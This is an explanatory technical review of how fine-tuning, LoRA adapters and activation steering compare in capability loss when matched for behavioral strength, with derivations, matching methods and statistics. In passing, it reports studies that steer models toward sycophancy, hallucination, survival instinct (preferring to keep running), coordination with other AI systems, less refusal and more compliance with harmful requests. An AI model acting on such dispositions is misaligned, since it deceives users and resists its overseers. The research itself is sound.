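# The capability cost of fine-tuning, LoRA and activation steering at equal behavioral strength

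## Three ways to change a model's behavior, and how to compare them at equal strength

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers often want to change how a finished model behaves, for instance to make it flatter users less or refuse dangerous requests more reliably. They can fine-tune it, which means retraining its weights, the billions of numbers set by earlier training. They can leave the weights unchanged and attach a small trained module, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Or they can use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state while it runs.

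Fine-tuning, LoRA and activation steering can also damage abilities they weren't meant to change, such as arithmetic or factual recall. Steering is often thought to do the least damage because it leaves the weights unchanged. This is hard to check from published results, since many comparisons are between a weak change made by one method and a strong change made by another, and stronger changes usually do more damage. A fair test compares the damage when all three methods shift the behavior by the same amount.

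### What each method changes

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers pass information to each other. Each token has a *residual stream*, the running sum of its original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a vector inserted halfway up the stack can influence everything the model writes afterwards. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each token's stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

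Full fine-tuning resumes training on new examples and can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the resulting weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original weights and ΔΦ is the change. Training finds ΔΦ by following the gradient of a loss, typically one that falls as the example answers become more probable given their prompts. ΔΦ has one entry per weight, or 175 billion for GPT-3. Some studies use "fine-tuning" to mean retraining only one layer or matrix, which is a narrower intervention.

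LoRA is based on a guess that the useful part of ΔΦ is simple. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns turns an input x into Wx. Hu and colleagues froze W and trained two thin matrices beside it, B (d × r) and A (r × k), so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. The rank r is small. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins. The adapter for this one matrix holds r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this count with a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, which for a square matrix gives 65,536 numbers against 16,777,216, or about 0.4 percent. A real adapter usually covers many matrices, and its owner can store it separately or merge it into the weights.

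Activation steering leaves the weight matrices unchanged and instead replaces the residual stream vector h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength. For a stream 4,096 wide, v has 4,096 entries, a sixteenth as many parameters as the adapter above. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, warned against making much of this saving. Wu estimated that a vector adds roughly 0.02 percent to the working memory of a typical 7-billion-parameter model at a context of about 4,000 tokens, while a rank-8 adapter at one layer adds 0.39 percent. Both are small, and the estimate assumes that the methods perform about equally well, which is in doubt.

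*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses all three methods as a term added to a layer's output. The term is ΔW h for retrained weights (plus a constant if training also changes the layer's bias), BA h for the adapter, and αv for steering. The first two depend on the input h, while steering adds the same vector to every token it is applied to. A rank-1 adapter lies between these cases. Its B is a single column b and its A a single row a, so BA h equals (a·h)b, which has a fixed direction and a weight that varies from token to token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes rank-1 adapters this way. The shared form also lets an experimenter adjust the strength of retrained weights or an adapter by multiplying ΔW or BA by a number, just as α multiplies v.

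### Where a steering vector comes from

The older recipe computes the vector from contrasting examples. The experimenter writes pairs of texts that share a prompt and differ in the answer, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite. The model processes both, the experimenter records the residual stream at the answer, subtracts the second recording from the first, and averages over all N pairs:

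v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Averaging tends to cancel differences specific to one pair and keep what the pairs have in common. An early version, Activation Addition, used a single pair and added the result at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced the version now widely used, which takes hundreds of pairs and adds the vector at every position after the prompt. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built such vectors from 900 pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 204 for corrigibility (accepting correction). The procedure needs only forward passes through the model, and it doesn't check that adding v will produce the behavior.

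To train a vector, the experimenter starts from some v, runs the model with v added, scores the output with a loss, and adjusts v by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA, three methods of this general type that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) discusses, minimize an ordinary fine-tuning loss. A trained vector is therefore closer to a LoRA adapter than to a mean difference in how it is produced.

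Xu and colleagues tested mean-difference and trained steering vectors in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, using a two-way personality test on which the unmodified model scored 50 percent. The model scored 53 percent with the mean-difference vector, 97 percent with a vector trained to imitate examples, and 98 percent with one trained on preferences between pairs of answers. A comparison of steering with LoRA could therefore come out either way depending on which vector the researchers used.

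### Measuring strength and cost

Behavioral strength is how strongly the modified model shows the target behavior on held-out prompts, by some stated measure. The measure that takes the least compute uses answer probabilities. Raj offered the model two answers to each question, computed e^z⁺/(e^z⁺ + e^z⁻) from the scores z⁺ and z⁻ that it assigned to them, and averaged over questions. This detects a shift even when the model's preferred answer stays the same. For free text, researchers mostly use a second language model as judge. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade each response 0 if the target concept was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clear. A few behaviors can be measured without a judge. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the length of a model's written reasoning by counting tokens.

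These measures can disagree. Raj took hallucination vectors that had passed selection on two-choice questions and tested them on open questions, with a judge scoring from 0 to 4. The unsteered models averaged 1.86. Steering toward hallucination gave about 2.08, and steering away from it also gave about 2.08. Sycophancy behaved as intended, at 1.35, 2.29 and 2.77 for negative, zero and positive steering. Two methods with equal answer probabilities may therefore be far apart in conversation, and a claim of equal strength holds only for the measure behind it. (Nobody had checked this judge's scores against human ratings, as Raj acknowledges.)

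Capability cost is the drop in performance, relative to the unmodified model, on tasks unrelated to the target behavior. Researchers usually measure it with multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds ordinary text, detects slight, widespread damage but doesn't show which abilities got worse. Tests of generated reasoning are more demanding because the model must write out a solution step by step, and an early mistake can make the rest wrong. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is the common choice for these tests.

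A capability test has to suit the intervention it measures. Bhandari and Wade first measured capability loss with MMLU in a single forward pass, steering only the last token position. Accuracy stayed flat over their whole range of coefficients, but the vector was applied only once per question, compared with hundreds of times in a generated answer. When they steered every position as a check, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36, and they switched to GSM8K with written-out solutions. The scoring there also needed correction because the program that extracted final answers had missed some correct ones, and an audit changed the marks on 1,644 items.

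### Ways to match

The most direct way to compare methods at equal strength is to choose a level of behavior, find the setting at which each method reaches it, and measure the capability lost at that setting. Bhandari and Wade did this for a single steering method on models stored at different numerical precision. They found the coefficient α* at which the effect reached half of its maximum (or 40 or 30 percent, where half was too damaging) and defined the loss as cap(0) − cap(α*), capability without steering minus capability at α*. The same subtraction works for adapters and retrained weights.

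The matching procedure is unreliable near the steering strength at which generations abruptly start to fail. When steering for reasoning length was strong enough, every generation failed to finish properly, and the scoring recorded its length as zero. For three of the four models, the procedure then treated that zero as the largest effect and based its target levels on it. Among the resulting estimates, the mean capability cost was 0.08 where fewer than 5 percent of generations had failed near the point where the effect crossed the target level, and 0.53 where 30 percent or more had. To avoid this problem, Bhandari and Wade discarded every coefficient with more than 10 percent failures before choosing a level.

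A second design sets a limit on capability loss and compares how much each method can change behavior within it. Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points and, for each, kept the coefficient that produced the largest behavioral gain without exceeding the limit. This design suits an operator who knows how much capability loss is tolerable.

Both designs measure single points on the behavior-capability frontier, the curve showing the greatest behavioral strength a method reaches at each level of capability loss. Comparing whole frontiers takes more work but is safer. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of every adjustable method among the 23 in their study and plotted side effects against the target behavior. One method is better than another overall only if its curve is better everywhere. If the curves cross, one method loses less capability for a gentle change and the other for a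 strong one, so a study at a single strength would show only which is better at that strength. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe losses from one steering method at one strength, and the researchers concede that lower strengths might have kept more accuracy and coherence.

An invented example shows why it matters to compare methods at equal strength. Method A raises the target behavior by 20 points and lowers capability by 1 point. Method B raises the behavior by 40 points and lowers capability by 3. A gains more behavior per point of capability lost, 20 points against about 13, but the two results are at different strengths. If the experimenter turned B down until it also gained 20 points, the capability it lost would depend on how that loss grows with strength.

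| Growth of cost with behavioral gain | B turned down to 20 points | A turned up to 40 points | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1.5 points | 2 points | A |
| With the square | 0.75 points | 4 points | B |

If cost grows as the p-th power of the gain, B costs 3/2ᵖ points at half strength, which is less than A's 1 point when p is above about 1.58. We can't estimate p from the two original measurements, so we would need more measurements at other strengths.

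Summaries that divide benefit by harm have the same weakness. *SteeringSafety* (2025) ranks steering methods by the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, meaning unintended change in other safety-related behaviors. On bias, one method earned ratios above 7 on two models despite low absolute effectiveness. A very weak intervention can score well just because it changes little. Strong interventions can cause the opposite confusion. In Yang and colleagues' English-language results on the small model Gemma-2-2B-it, LoRA raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.30, while A-PSR, a trained steering method that adapts its strength to each token, raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. These results don't show which method would lower relevance less at equal strength.

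### Substitutes that do not equalize behavior

Finding equal strength requires a sweep for every method. Matching the lengths of steering vectors would be easier, but it doesn't ensure equal strength. At 109 steering settings, Raj replaced the contrastive vector with random vectors of the same length, 20 per setting, and the average gain in the probability of the target answer fell from 12.4 points to 0.1. The effect of a given length also depends on the model. Bhandari and Wade found that the average residual stream norm at the steered layer was 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B, so a vector long enough to overwhelm Llama's activations would barely change Gemma's. Dividing the length of αv by the typical length of h, as Raj does, puts the size of the interventions on one scale, but their effects still differ. According to work reviewed in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), some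 concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that adding their vector produces the opposite of the intended effect.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of behavioral strength. The mean-difference vector that left the personality test score near chance had as many entries as the trained vector that brought it to 97 percent. A more elaborate update doesn't guarantee a stronger effect either. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, reinforcement learning changed the weights of Wan2.1, a video-generation model. A low-rank copy of that change recovered 69.7 percent of the gain in reward, while steering vectors recovered 111.9 percent.

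Comparing methods on equal training data, the most natural-looking control, does not compare them at equal behavioral strength. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares LoRA with SKOP, a steering method designed to spare the model's attention, on truthful question answering with the same number of examples for each. LoRA changed the behavior less and lost more general performance at every data size. This is good evidence about learning from few examples, but it doesn't show how much general performance LoRA would lose with enough data to match SKOP's effect. Yang and colleagues found that mean-difference vectors keep a relatively large share of their full effect with only a handful of examples, whereas LoRA and several trained steering methods need more. A small dataset therefore favors mean-difference vectors.

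### What else has to be fair

Matching the behavior removes the largest distortion, but others remain, and unequal tuning effort is probably the hardest to spot. Trying a new steering coefficient takes some inference runs, while trying a new learning rate or rank for an adapter takes a training run. Researchers can therefore easily try a dozen coefficients but only one adapter recipe, and the method they tuned more then looks better for that reason alone. Compute also limits testing. Yang and colleagues trained and evaluated supervised fine-tuning on 20 concepts and the other methods on up to 500.

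The training objective can matter as much as the method. When Xu and colleagues retrained a single matrix type in Qwen-2.5-7B, switching from imitation to a preference objective raised a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency from 1.13 to 1.42 out of 2. Comparing a preference-trained vector with an imitation-trained adapter would wrongly attribute that difference to steering. Methods that share a dataset can also train on different parts of it. *Steer2Edit* (2026) used the dataset that had supplied its steering vectors for full fine-tuning and a rank-1 adapter, but trained both only on the positive examples, leaving out the counterexamples that a contrastive vector subtracts.

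The choice of layers can also bias the comparison. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) applied steering after every block of the network and LoRA to the final MLP weight (the last matrix of the feed-forward part of a layer). Steering also used one dataset for its vectors and another for its coefficients, while LoRA trained on the second alone. This setup can show whether a particular steering package beats a particular LoRA package. Restricting every method to the same layer does not solve the problem, because the best layer varies between models. In Raj's search, it was roughly a third to halfway up three of the models and about two thirds up the fourth.

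Finally, the chosen setting needs to be confirmed on new data. When someone tries nine coefficients and keeps the best, its score is partly luck, which does not carry over to new questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they selected each method's working strength on the evaluation set itself, which may inflate the result. Raj froze the layer and coefficient before opening the held-out questions. The behavioral gains barely changed, averaging 12.5 points before and 12.4 after, but the capability limits held less reliably.

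### Small costs and measurement noise

Capability drops of one or two points are common in this literature, and they are close to the sampling error of the benchmarks. Suppose a model answers 65 percent of 1,500 questions correctly, where 1,500 is the size of Raj's MMLU samples. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,500), or about 1.2 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.4 points either way. For the difference between two independent runs, the standard error grows to 1.7 points, so even a true drop of 3 points could be mistaken for chance.

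A paired test is much more precise. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, and only the questions whose result changes add to the noise. If 45 of 1,500 answers change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the net loss is 15 questions, or 1 point, with a standard error of about √75 / 1,500, or 0.58 points. That is about a third of the standard error for two independent runs, but the confidence interval still just includes zero. If only 20 answers change to wrong and 5 to right, the loss is still 1 point, but the standard error falls to 0.33 points and the interval excludes zero. Telling two methods apart takes even more questions. If the two modified models differ in correctness on 5 percent of questions, separating losses of 0.75 and 1 point, as in the invented example, would take about 31,000 questions, more than twice the number in the MMLU test set.

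Raj builds this uncertainty into the budget by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, to stay within the permitted loss. A 1-point budget can then reject harmless settings simply because the sample is small. With 200 math problems per measurement, Bhandari and Wade could not reach a conclusion about any single model. When they pooled three models, they found that the extra capability loss from steering at 8-bit precision was −1.0 point, with a 90 percent interval from −2.6 to +0.7. The whole interval fell within the 3-point margin they had set beforehand, so they could conclude that the losses were equivalent, which is a stronger claim than failing to find a difference.

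Measurements of behavior are often even noisier than measurements of capability. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering* used 50 test prompts per task, which gives a standard error of about 7 points when the success rate is near one half. Two methods that appear equally strong may therefore differ by 10 points or more, and a mismatch that large distorts the estimate of which method reduces capability less.

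## What theory predicts about the cost of each method

### A steering vector is a change of bias

A linear layer computes Wh + b, where the constant vector b is called the bias. Xu and colleagues also write the terms that the three methods add to its output as changes to W and b, in one affine form (a matrix product plus a constant):

h′ = (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

Here m sets the strength, as α does for steering. Retraining can change both W and b, LoRA changes only W, and steering changes only b, with Δb = v.

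Anyone with access to the weights could save a steering vector as a bias. In a standard transformer, adding the scaled vector mv to the bias of a block's last matrix gives exactly the same outputs as adding it to the residual stream after that block at every token. (Llama's layers have no biases, so one would have to be added.) Contrastive Activation Addition steers only the tokens after the prompt, so it is equivalent to a bias that takes effect at that point. "Weight-free" therefore describes where the change is stored, and fine-tuning could have produced the same computation. Leaving the weight files unchanged makes steering easy to remove, but it can't by itself protect arithmetic or factual recall.

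### Constant and input-dependent shifts

The remaining difference is that a steering vector adds the same shift for every input, while the shift from a weight update, mΔW h, may be large for one input and zero for another.

In two dimensions, let t = (1, 0) be an input on which the behavior should appear, s = (0, 1) an unrelated input, and v = (1, 1) the shift that produces the behavior. Steering adds v to both inputs. The rank-1 update ΔW = v tᵀ, a matrix whose two rows are both (1, 0), gives ΔW t = (1, 1) and ΔW s = (0, 0). It therefore matches steering's behavioral strength on t and leaves s unchanged. However, the update can overshoot on larger inputs, because it shifts 3t by 3v, while steering still shifts it by v.

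This selectivity should favor weight updates when the behavior belongs to a recognizable kind of request, as refusing dangerous requests plausibly does, and the capabilities worth protecting belong to other kinds. If the behavior should appear everywhere, as with a formal tone, selectivity matters less and a constant shift is at less of a disadvantage. A vector may also shift unrelated inputs harmlessly, because later layers may not use that direction when processing them, and a stream of 4,096 numbers has plenty of room for such directions.

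Orthogonal inputs are a best case, though. Suppose instead that t = (3, 1) and s = (3, −1), which share a large first component. Three different rank-1 updates of the form v aᵀ all move t by exactly v:

| Row vector a | Shift of t | Shift of s | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | v | 0.8v | Gradient descent from zero on t alone |
| (1/6, 1/2) | v | 0 | Training on t, and on s with a penalty for any change |
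| (1/3, 0) | v | v | An update that reads only the shared component |

The first row follows from how gradient descent works. Each step on a linear layer adds a multiple of g hᵀ to ΔW, where h is a training input and g is a direction at the layer's output. The total update is a sum of these terms, so it changes the layer's output for any other input to the extent that the input resembles the training inputs. The third update treats t and s exactly as a steering vector does. A loss computed on t alone is the same for all three updates, so a fine-tuning set that contains only examples of the behavior doesn't favor a selective update. Adding ordinary requests with ordinary answers would favor one, but it couldn't make a fixed vector selective in the same way, because the vector shifts t and s equally. An operator can still choose which requests to steer.

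### How closely steering can imitate a weight update

If the shift may depend on the input, steering gets much closer to fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out how close for the gated MLP, the kind of feed-forward sublayer that Llama, Gemma and Qwen use. Its input h passes through two matrices, G and U. A nonlinear function φ is applied to Gh, the result multiplies Uh entry by entry (written ⊙), and a third matrix D brings the product back to the width of the stream:

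MLP(h) = D f, where f = φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh

Suppose someone steers before the MLP by adding a small δ to h. To first order, meaning that we drop terms with squares and higher powers of the change, the output moves by

D[(φ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh) ⊙ Gδ + φ(Gh) ⊙ Uδ]

Small changes to the three weight matrices move it by

ΔD f + D[(φ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh) ⊙ ΔG h + φ(Gh) ⊙ ΔU h]

The bracketed expressions have the same form, with Gδ in place of ΔG h and Uδ in place of ΔU h. Steering before the MLP produces no term that corresponds to ΔD f, the effect of retraining the last matrix. Steering after the MLP can produce one because it adds δ directly to the output.

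This equivalence is looser than its name suggests. A single δ must replace both ΔG h and ΔU h, which change with h, so a δ that reproduces fine-tuning on every input must also change with h. The steering in this paper mostly uses such a δ. It trains two thin matrices, P and Q, and adds P φ(Qh) to the stream. φ is usually the identity, so the added term is PQh, which has the same form as a LoRA adapter but is applied to the stream instead of alongside a weight matrix.

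The researchers steer after the whole block, once the layer has added its output back into the stream. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output had only 40 to 70 percent of the magnitude of the block's output, with attention and the earlier contents of the stream supplying the rest. An adapter that reads only the MLP's output misses those contributions. If D were zero, for instance, the adapter would receive a zero vector for every input and could only add a constant. For a fixed vector v, the position makes no difference, because adding v before or after the final sum gives the same total.

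Even when applied after the block, steering can't reproduce every change that fine-tuning can make. A block computes x + W F(x), where x arrives through the skip connection (the path that carries the residual stream past the layer) and F(x) represents the MLP's internal features. Retraining W changes how much of each feature the block adds but leaves x unchanged, because the skip connection has no weights. Steering after the block acts on the sum, so it can't adjust the two parts separately.

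In one dimension, let F(x) be x for positive inputs and zero otherwise, with W = 1. The block's output then has slope 1 below zero and slope 2 above it. Retraining W changes only the upper slope. Linear steering multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so the upper one stays twice the lower. Adding a fixed vector moves the whole graph up or down. Producing a slope of 2 on both sides requires both retraining W and linear steering. The proposition behind this example assumes that F is fixed, but full fine-tuning of a deep network can also change F, so real weight updates are less restricted than the example suggests.

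To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained each method on six benchmarks of commonsense questions, math and nested list operations, then tested it on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. The figures below are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | Input-dependent steering, rank 8 | One fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
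| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

Input-dependent steering stayed within a point of full fine-tuning with about a tenth of LoRA's parameters. It scored higher than LoRA on the two small models and lower on Qwen. Fixed vectors, the usual form of activation steering, trailed in every comparison and fell 11.8 points short on the list task with Qwen. Some of the gaps are within noise. Full fine-tuning had only one run per task, and LoRA's results on one commonsense benchmark had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across five runs of the smallest Llama.

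All of these numbers measure how well a method learns a task, not how much the model forgets. Nobody tested whether a model trained on one benchmark got worse at other tasks, and the researchers list side effects among the things they did not study comprehensively. Two methods that reach the same accuracy on the trained task would be a good starting point for comparing capability loss, but the comparison also requires measuring performance on other tasks. The derivation also holds only for small changes, whereas capability losses tend to appear when changes are large.

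### Linear gain and quadratic loss

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argued that the behavioral gain from steering grows in proportion to the size of the vector, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square. A small vector would then change behavior with little loss of helpfulness. They score behavior from −1 to +1, as the probability of an answer that shows the behavior minus the probability of one that doesn't. They measure helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question.

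The argument needs three assumptions:

- The change that steering causes in the model's final layer grows in proportion to the steering coefficient m, at a rate λ.
- On prompts that concern the behavior, this change separates the desired answers from the undesired ones by at least a margin γ.
- On unrelated questions, the change adds random noise of standard deviation σ (per unit of change) to the scores of the likely answers, with no preference for right or wrong ones.

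From the first two they derive a lower bound on the behavior score, tanh(γλm + artanh B₀), where B₀ is the score without steering. The tanh function is S-shaped, so the bound rises roughly in a straight line and levels off near 1. The first and third give an upper bound on helpfulness:

P(m) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)c(1 + k²m²/2)]

P₀ is helpfulness without steering, k combines λ and σ with a factor that depends on the question, and c is a number up to 1 that measures how tight the bound is.

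The square comes from cancellation. Take questions with two possible answers, on which the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.80. Noise that raises the correct answer's score by 0.5 on half the questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the others gives probabilities of 0.87 and 0.71. The average is 0.788, a loss of 1.2 points. Doubling the noise brings the average to 0.756, a loss of 4.4 points, or nearly four times as much. (If the model began at 0.20, the same noise would raise the average, so a benchmark full of questions that the model usually gets wrong can hide damage.)

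Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, steering the models toward or away from complying with harmful requests and agreeing with racist statements. Fitting the two curves to their measurements gave γλ between 0.5 and 3, and k between 0.33 and 0.66. The table below uses γλ = 1 and k = 0.5 from those ranges. The other values, B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8 and c = 1, are invented, and the table treats both bounds as exact.

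| Coefficient m | Behavior score | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The first unit of steering raises the behavior score by 0.92 and lowers helpfulness by 2 points. Going from 2 to 4 units raises the behavior score by another 0.10 and lowers helpfulness by about 16 points.

For a comparison at equal strength, we can solve the first formula for the m that reaches a chosen behavior score and put it into the second. The rate λ cancels, and the noise term becomes proportional to (σ/γ)². The length of a vector therefore doesn't matter. Its cost depends on how much of the final-layer change goes toward the behavior and how much scatters over everything else. The prediction is also very sensitive to that ratio. When Wolf and colleagues estimated γλ from the final layer instead of fitting it to behavior,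 they got 0.1 to 0.4, a difference they attribute to the wide range of coefficients that the estimate has to cover. With γλ = 0.3, reaching a score of 0.42 would cost 17 points instead of 2. (Their proof also arrives at half the rate that the theorem states, which would double the coefficient needed for anyone who computed it from the measured margin.)

The theorem on helpfulness is weaker than the summary "quadratic loss" suggests. Its upper bound guarantees some loss under strong steering, but it can't show that gentle steering is safe, since actual helpfulness may be far below the bound. The bound is also loose. Wolf and colleagues found c to be at most about 0.5, and with c = 0.5 the bound in the example starts at 0.89 and doesn't fall below the original 0.80 until m reaches 2.8. They report that m = 2.5 was enough to turn the behavior scores in their experiments from negative to positive,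 so the theorem is consistent with no loss over much of the useful range. The extension to longer answers is weaker still, because it holds with probability at least 1 − 2N/T for an answer of N tokens and T likely candidates per token, which guarantees nothing at five tokens when T is 10.

The case for a quadratic loss at low strength depends mainly on the random-noise assumption and on measurement, and both have some support. On MMLU questions, the shifts in the ten most likely tokens' scores relative to the correct answer were roughly normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to m. Performance on MMLU and on a coding benchmark peaked near m = 0 and fell in a roughly parabolic curve.

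### Extending the argument to weight updates

Wolf and colleagues suggest a link between steering and fine-tuning. They show that if a gradient step on a preference loss moves each hidden representation along its own gradient, the step is equivalent to steering with a coefficient equal to the learning rate. But ordinary training updates the weights. In a linear layer, one step shifts the layer's output for an input h by a sum of terms, each proportional to hᵢ·h for a training input hᵢ, so the size of the shift depends on how closely h resembles the training inputs. The shift is the same for every h if training changes only the bias, which is equivalent to training a steering vector.

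The linear gain should also hold when someone scales a finished update by m. For small m, the final-layer change is still proportional to m, and an update trained for a behavior should shift the model toward the desired answers on prompts that call for that behavior. Xu and colleagues found such a nearly linear region for vectors, adapters and retrained weights.

The quadratic loss carries over to a weight update only if the effect on unrelated questions is still random, and its size must then be estimated separately. A vector shifts the layer's output equally on target and unrelated inputs, whereas the ratio of the two shifts under a weight update depends on training. If later layers pass the shifts on in proportion, the update that moved s by 0.8v would have 0.64 times the noise term of a vector at equal strength, and the fully selective update would have none. Wolf and colleagues likewise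 expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better, because its many small steps need not add random noise to other abilities, but they left the analysis to future work.

A weight update can also do worse than random noise. If training pushed the model toward short or evasive answers on every question, its effects on unrelated questions would share a direction and no longer cancel out. In the two-answer example, lowering the correct answer's score by 0.25 on every question loses 4.3 points, and lowering it by 0.5 loses 9.2, so the loss is roughly linear from the start. A steering vector that pointed in such a direction would do the same. Training on data that includes ordinary tasks could reverse the effect and improve helpfulness.

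Increasing the multiplier m also differs from training for longer. Increasing m moves the model along a straight line, whereas successive training steps change both the direction and the size of ΔW. A model trained for twice as long may show a stronger behavior without having moved twice as far, so the loss could follow a different curve over a training run than over a sweep of m.

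## Studies that raise steering strength and measure capability

If Wolf and colleagues are right, weak steering should reduce a model's capability only slightly, and strong steering should reduce it a lot. Researchers have tested this by raising one steering method's coefficient step by step and measuring the model's other abilities as they go. Their results range from a loss of under one percentage point to a near-total collapse, partly because they steered at different strengths and partly because they used different capability tests.

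### Steering under a capability limit

Raj did the most to keep tuning and testing separate. Raj steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 7B) with mean-difference vectors for seven behaviors: sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, refusal, survival instinct (preferring to keep running), myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards) and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

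Raj first chose the layer by behavior alone. A quick scan of every layer at coefficients −1 and +1 located the region where steering worked best, and a finer search tried nine coefficients from −2 to +2 at up to nine layers around it. Raj then tested the coefficients at the chosen layer on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a short scene). For each behavior and direction, a coefficient had to stay within the limit of 1, 3 or 5 points on all three benchmarks. Another layer might have produced the same behavior with less damage, but Raj chose the layer before measuring capability. The losses therefore reflect a sensible way to tune steering, but may be larger than the smallest it can achieve.

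Four models, seven behaviors and two directions (more or less of the behavior) make 56 combinations. Raj retested the selected settings, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if its behavioral gain was still clearly above zero and its capability losses were within the limit.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable nonzero coefficient | Survived the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
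| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioral effect, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit. The other 15 did not necessarily lose more than a point, because the whole confidence interval had to stay within the limit, and a harmless intervention can easily fail that test. If steering changes 3 percent of answers, as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, its true effect on accuracy is zero. On 1,500 questions, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.88 points either side of the measured change, so such a setting passes only if its measured loss is below 0.12 points. It would pass about 61 percent of the time on MMLU, the same on HellaSwag, and about 51 percent of the time on the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions. If the three results are independent, it would pass all three less than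 one time in five.

At the 3-point limit the same setting would pass almost every time, so some of the rise in survival rate from 37.5 to 72.7 percent is statistical. Raj also warns that the low survival rate at 1 point may reflect cautious intervals. At 3 points, 11 of the 55 settings broke the capability limit on new questions and 7 no longer had a clear behavioral effect, including 3 that failed on both counts. For Qwen2.5, 12 of 14 settings survived, compared with 8 of 14 for Mistral.

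### Abilities outside the limit

Raj then tested the settings frozen at the 3-point limit on abilities that had not been used to choose them. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss permitted on the multiple-choice tests. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.63 percent, meaning the model assigned a typical token about 6 percent less probability.

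The GSM8K figure is rough, because each condition used the same 64 questions. If steering changed the result on a fifth of them, the 95 percent interval would be about plus or minus 11 points, and the test would miss a true loss of 10 points more often than not. This helps explain why only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a loss whose interval excluded zero. Chance alone would produce one or two such losses, so the average drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The average also includes settings that failed the capability retest, so it may overstate the loss for those that passed.

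Both losses grew with the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the language-modeling loss on WikiText-2 and 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K.

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU cannot show whether a model can finish an open-ended answer. At the same frozen settings, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 answers within 4,096 tokens when Raj steered it away from refusal, and 5 of 24 when he steered it toward hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before a judge scored the rest, so the behavior scores cover only prompts that every version of the model finished. The refusal vector also worked in only one direction. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, steering away from refusal lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward refusal also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51.

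### Cost at a fixed behavioral effect

Bhandari and Wade tested whether steering does more harm in a quantized model, one whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Because they matched the behavioral effect before measuring the capability loss, their results also show how large that loss is at a defined steering strength.

They stored each model at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision and computed a separate vector from each version. They took the target level of behavior from the 16-bit model, then used each version's response curve to find the coefficient that reached it. Lower precision hardly changed the vectors' direction. Their cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors, where 1 means the same direction, was at least 0.989 at 8 bits and at least 0.945 at 4 bits.

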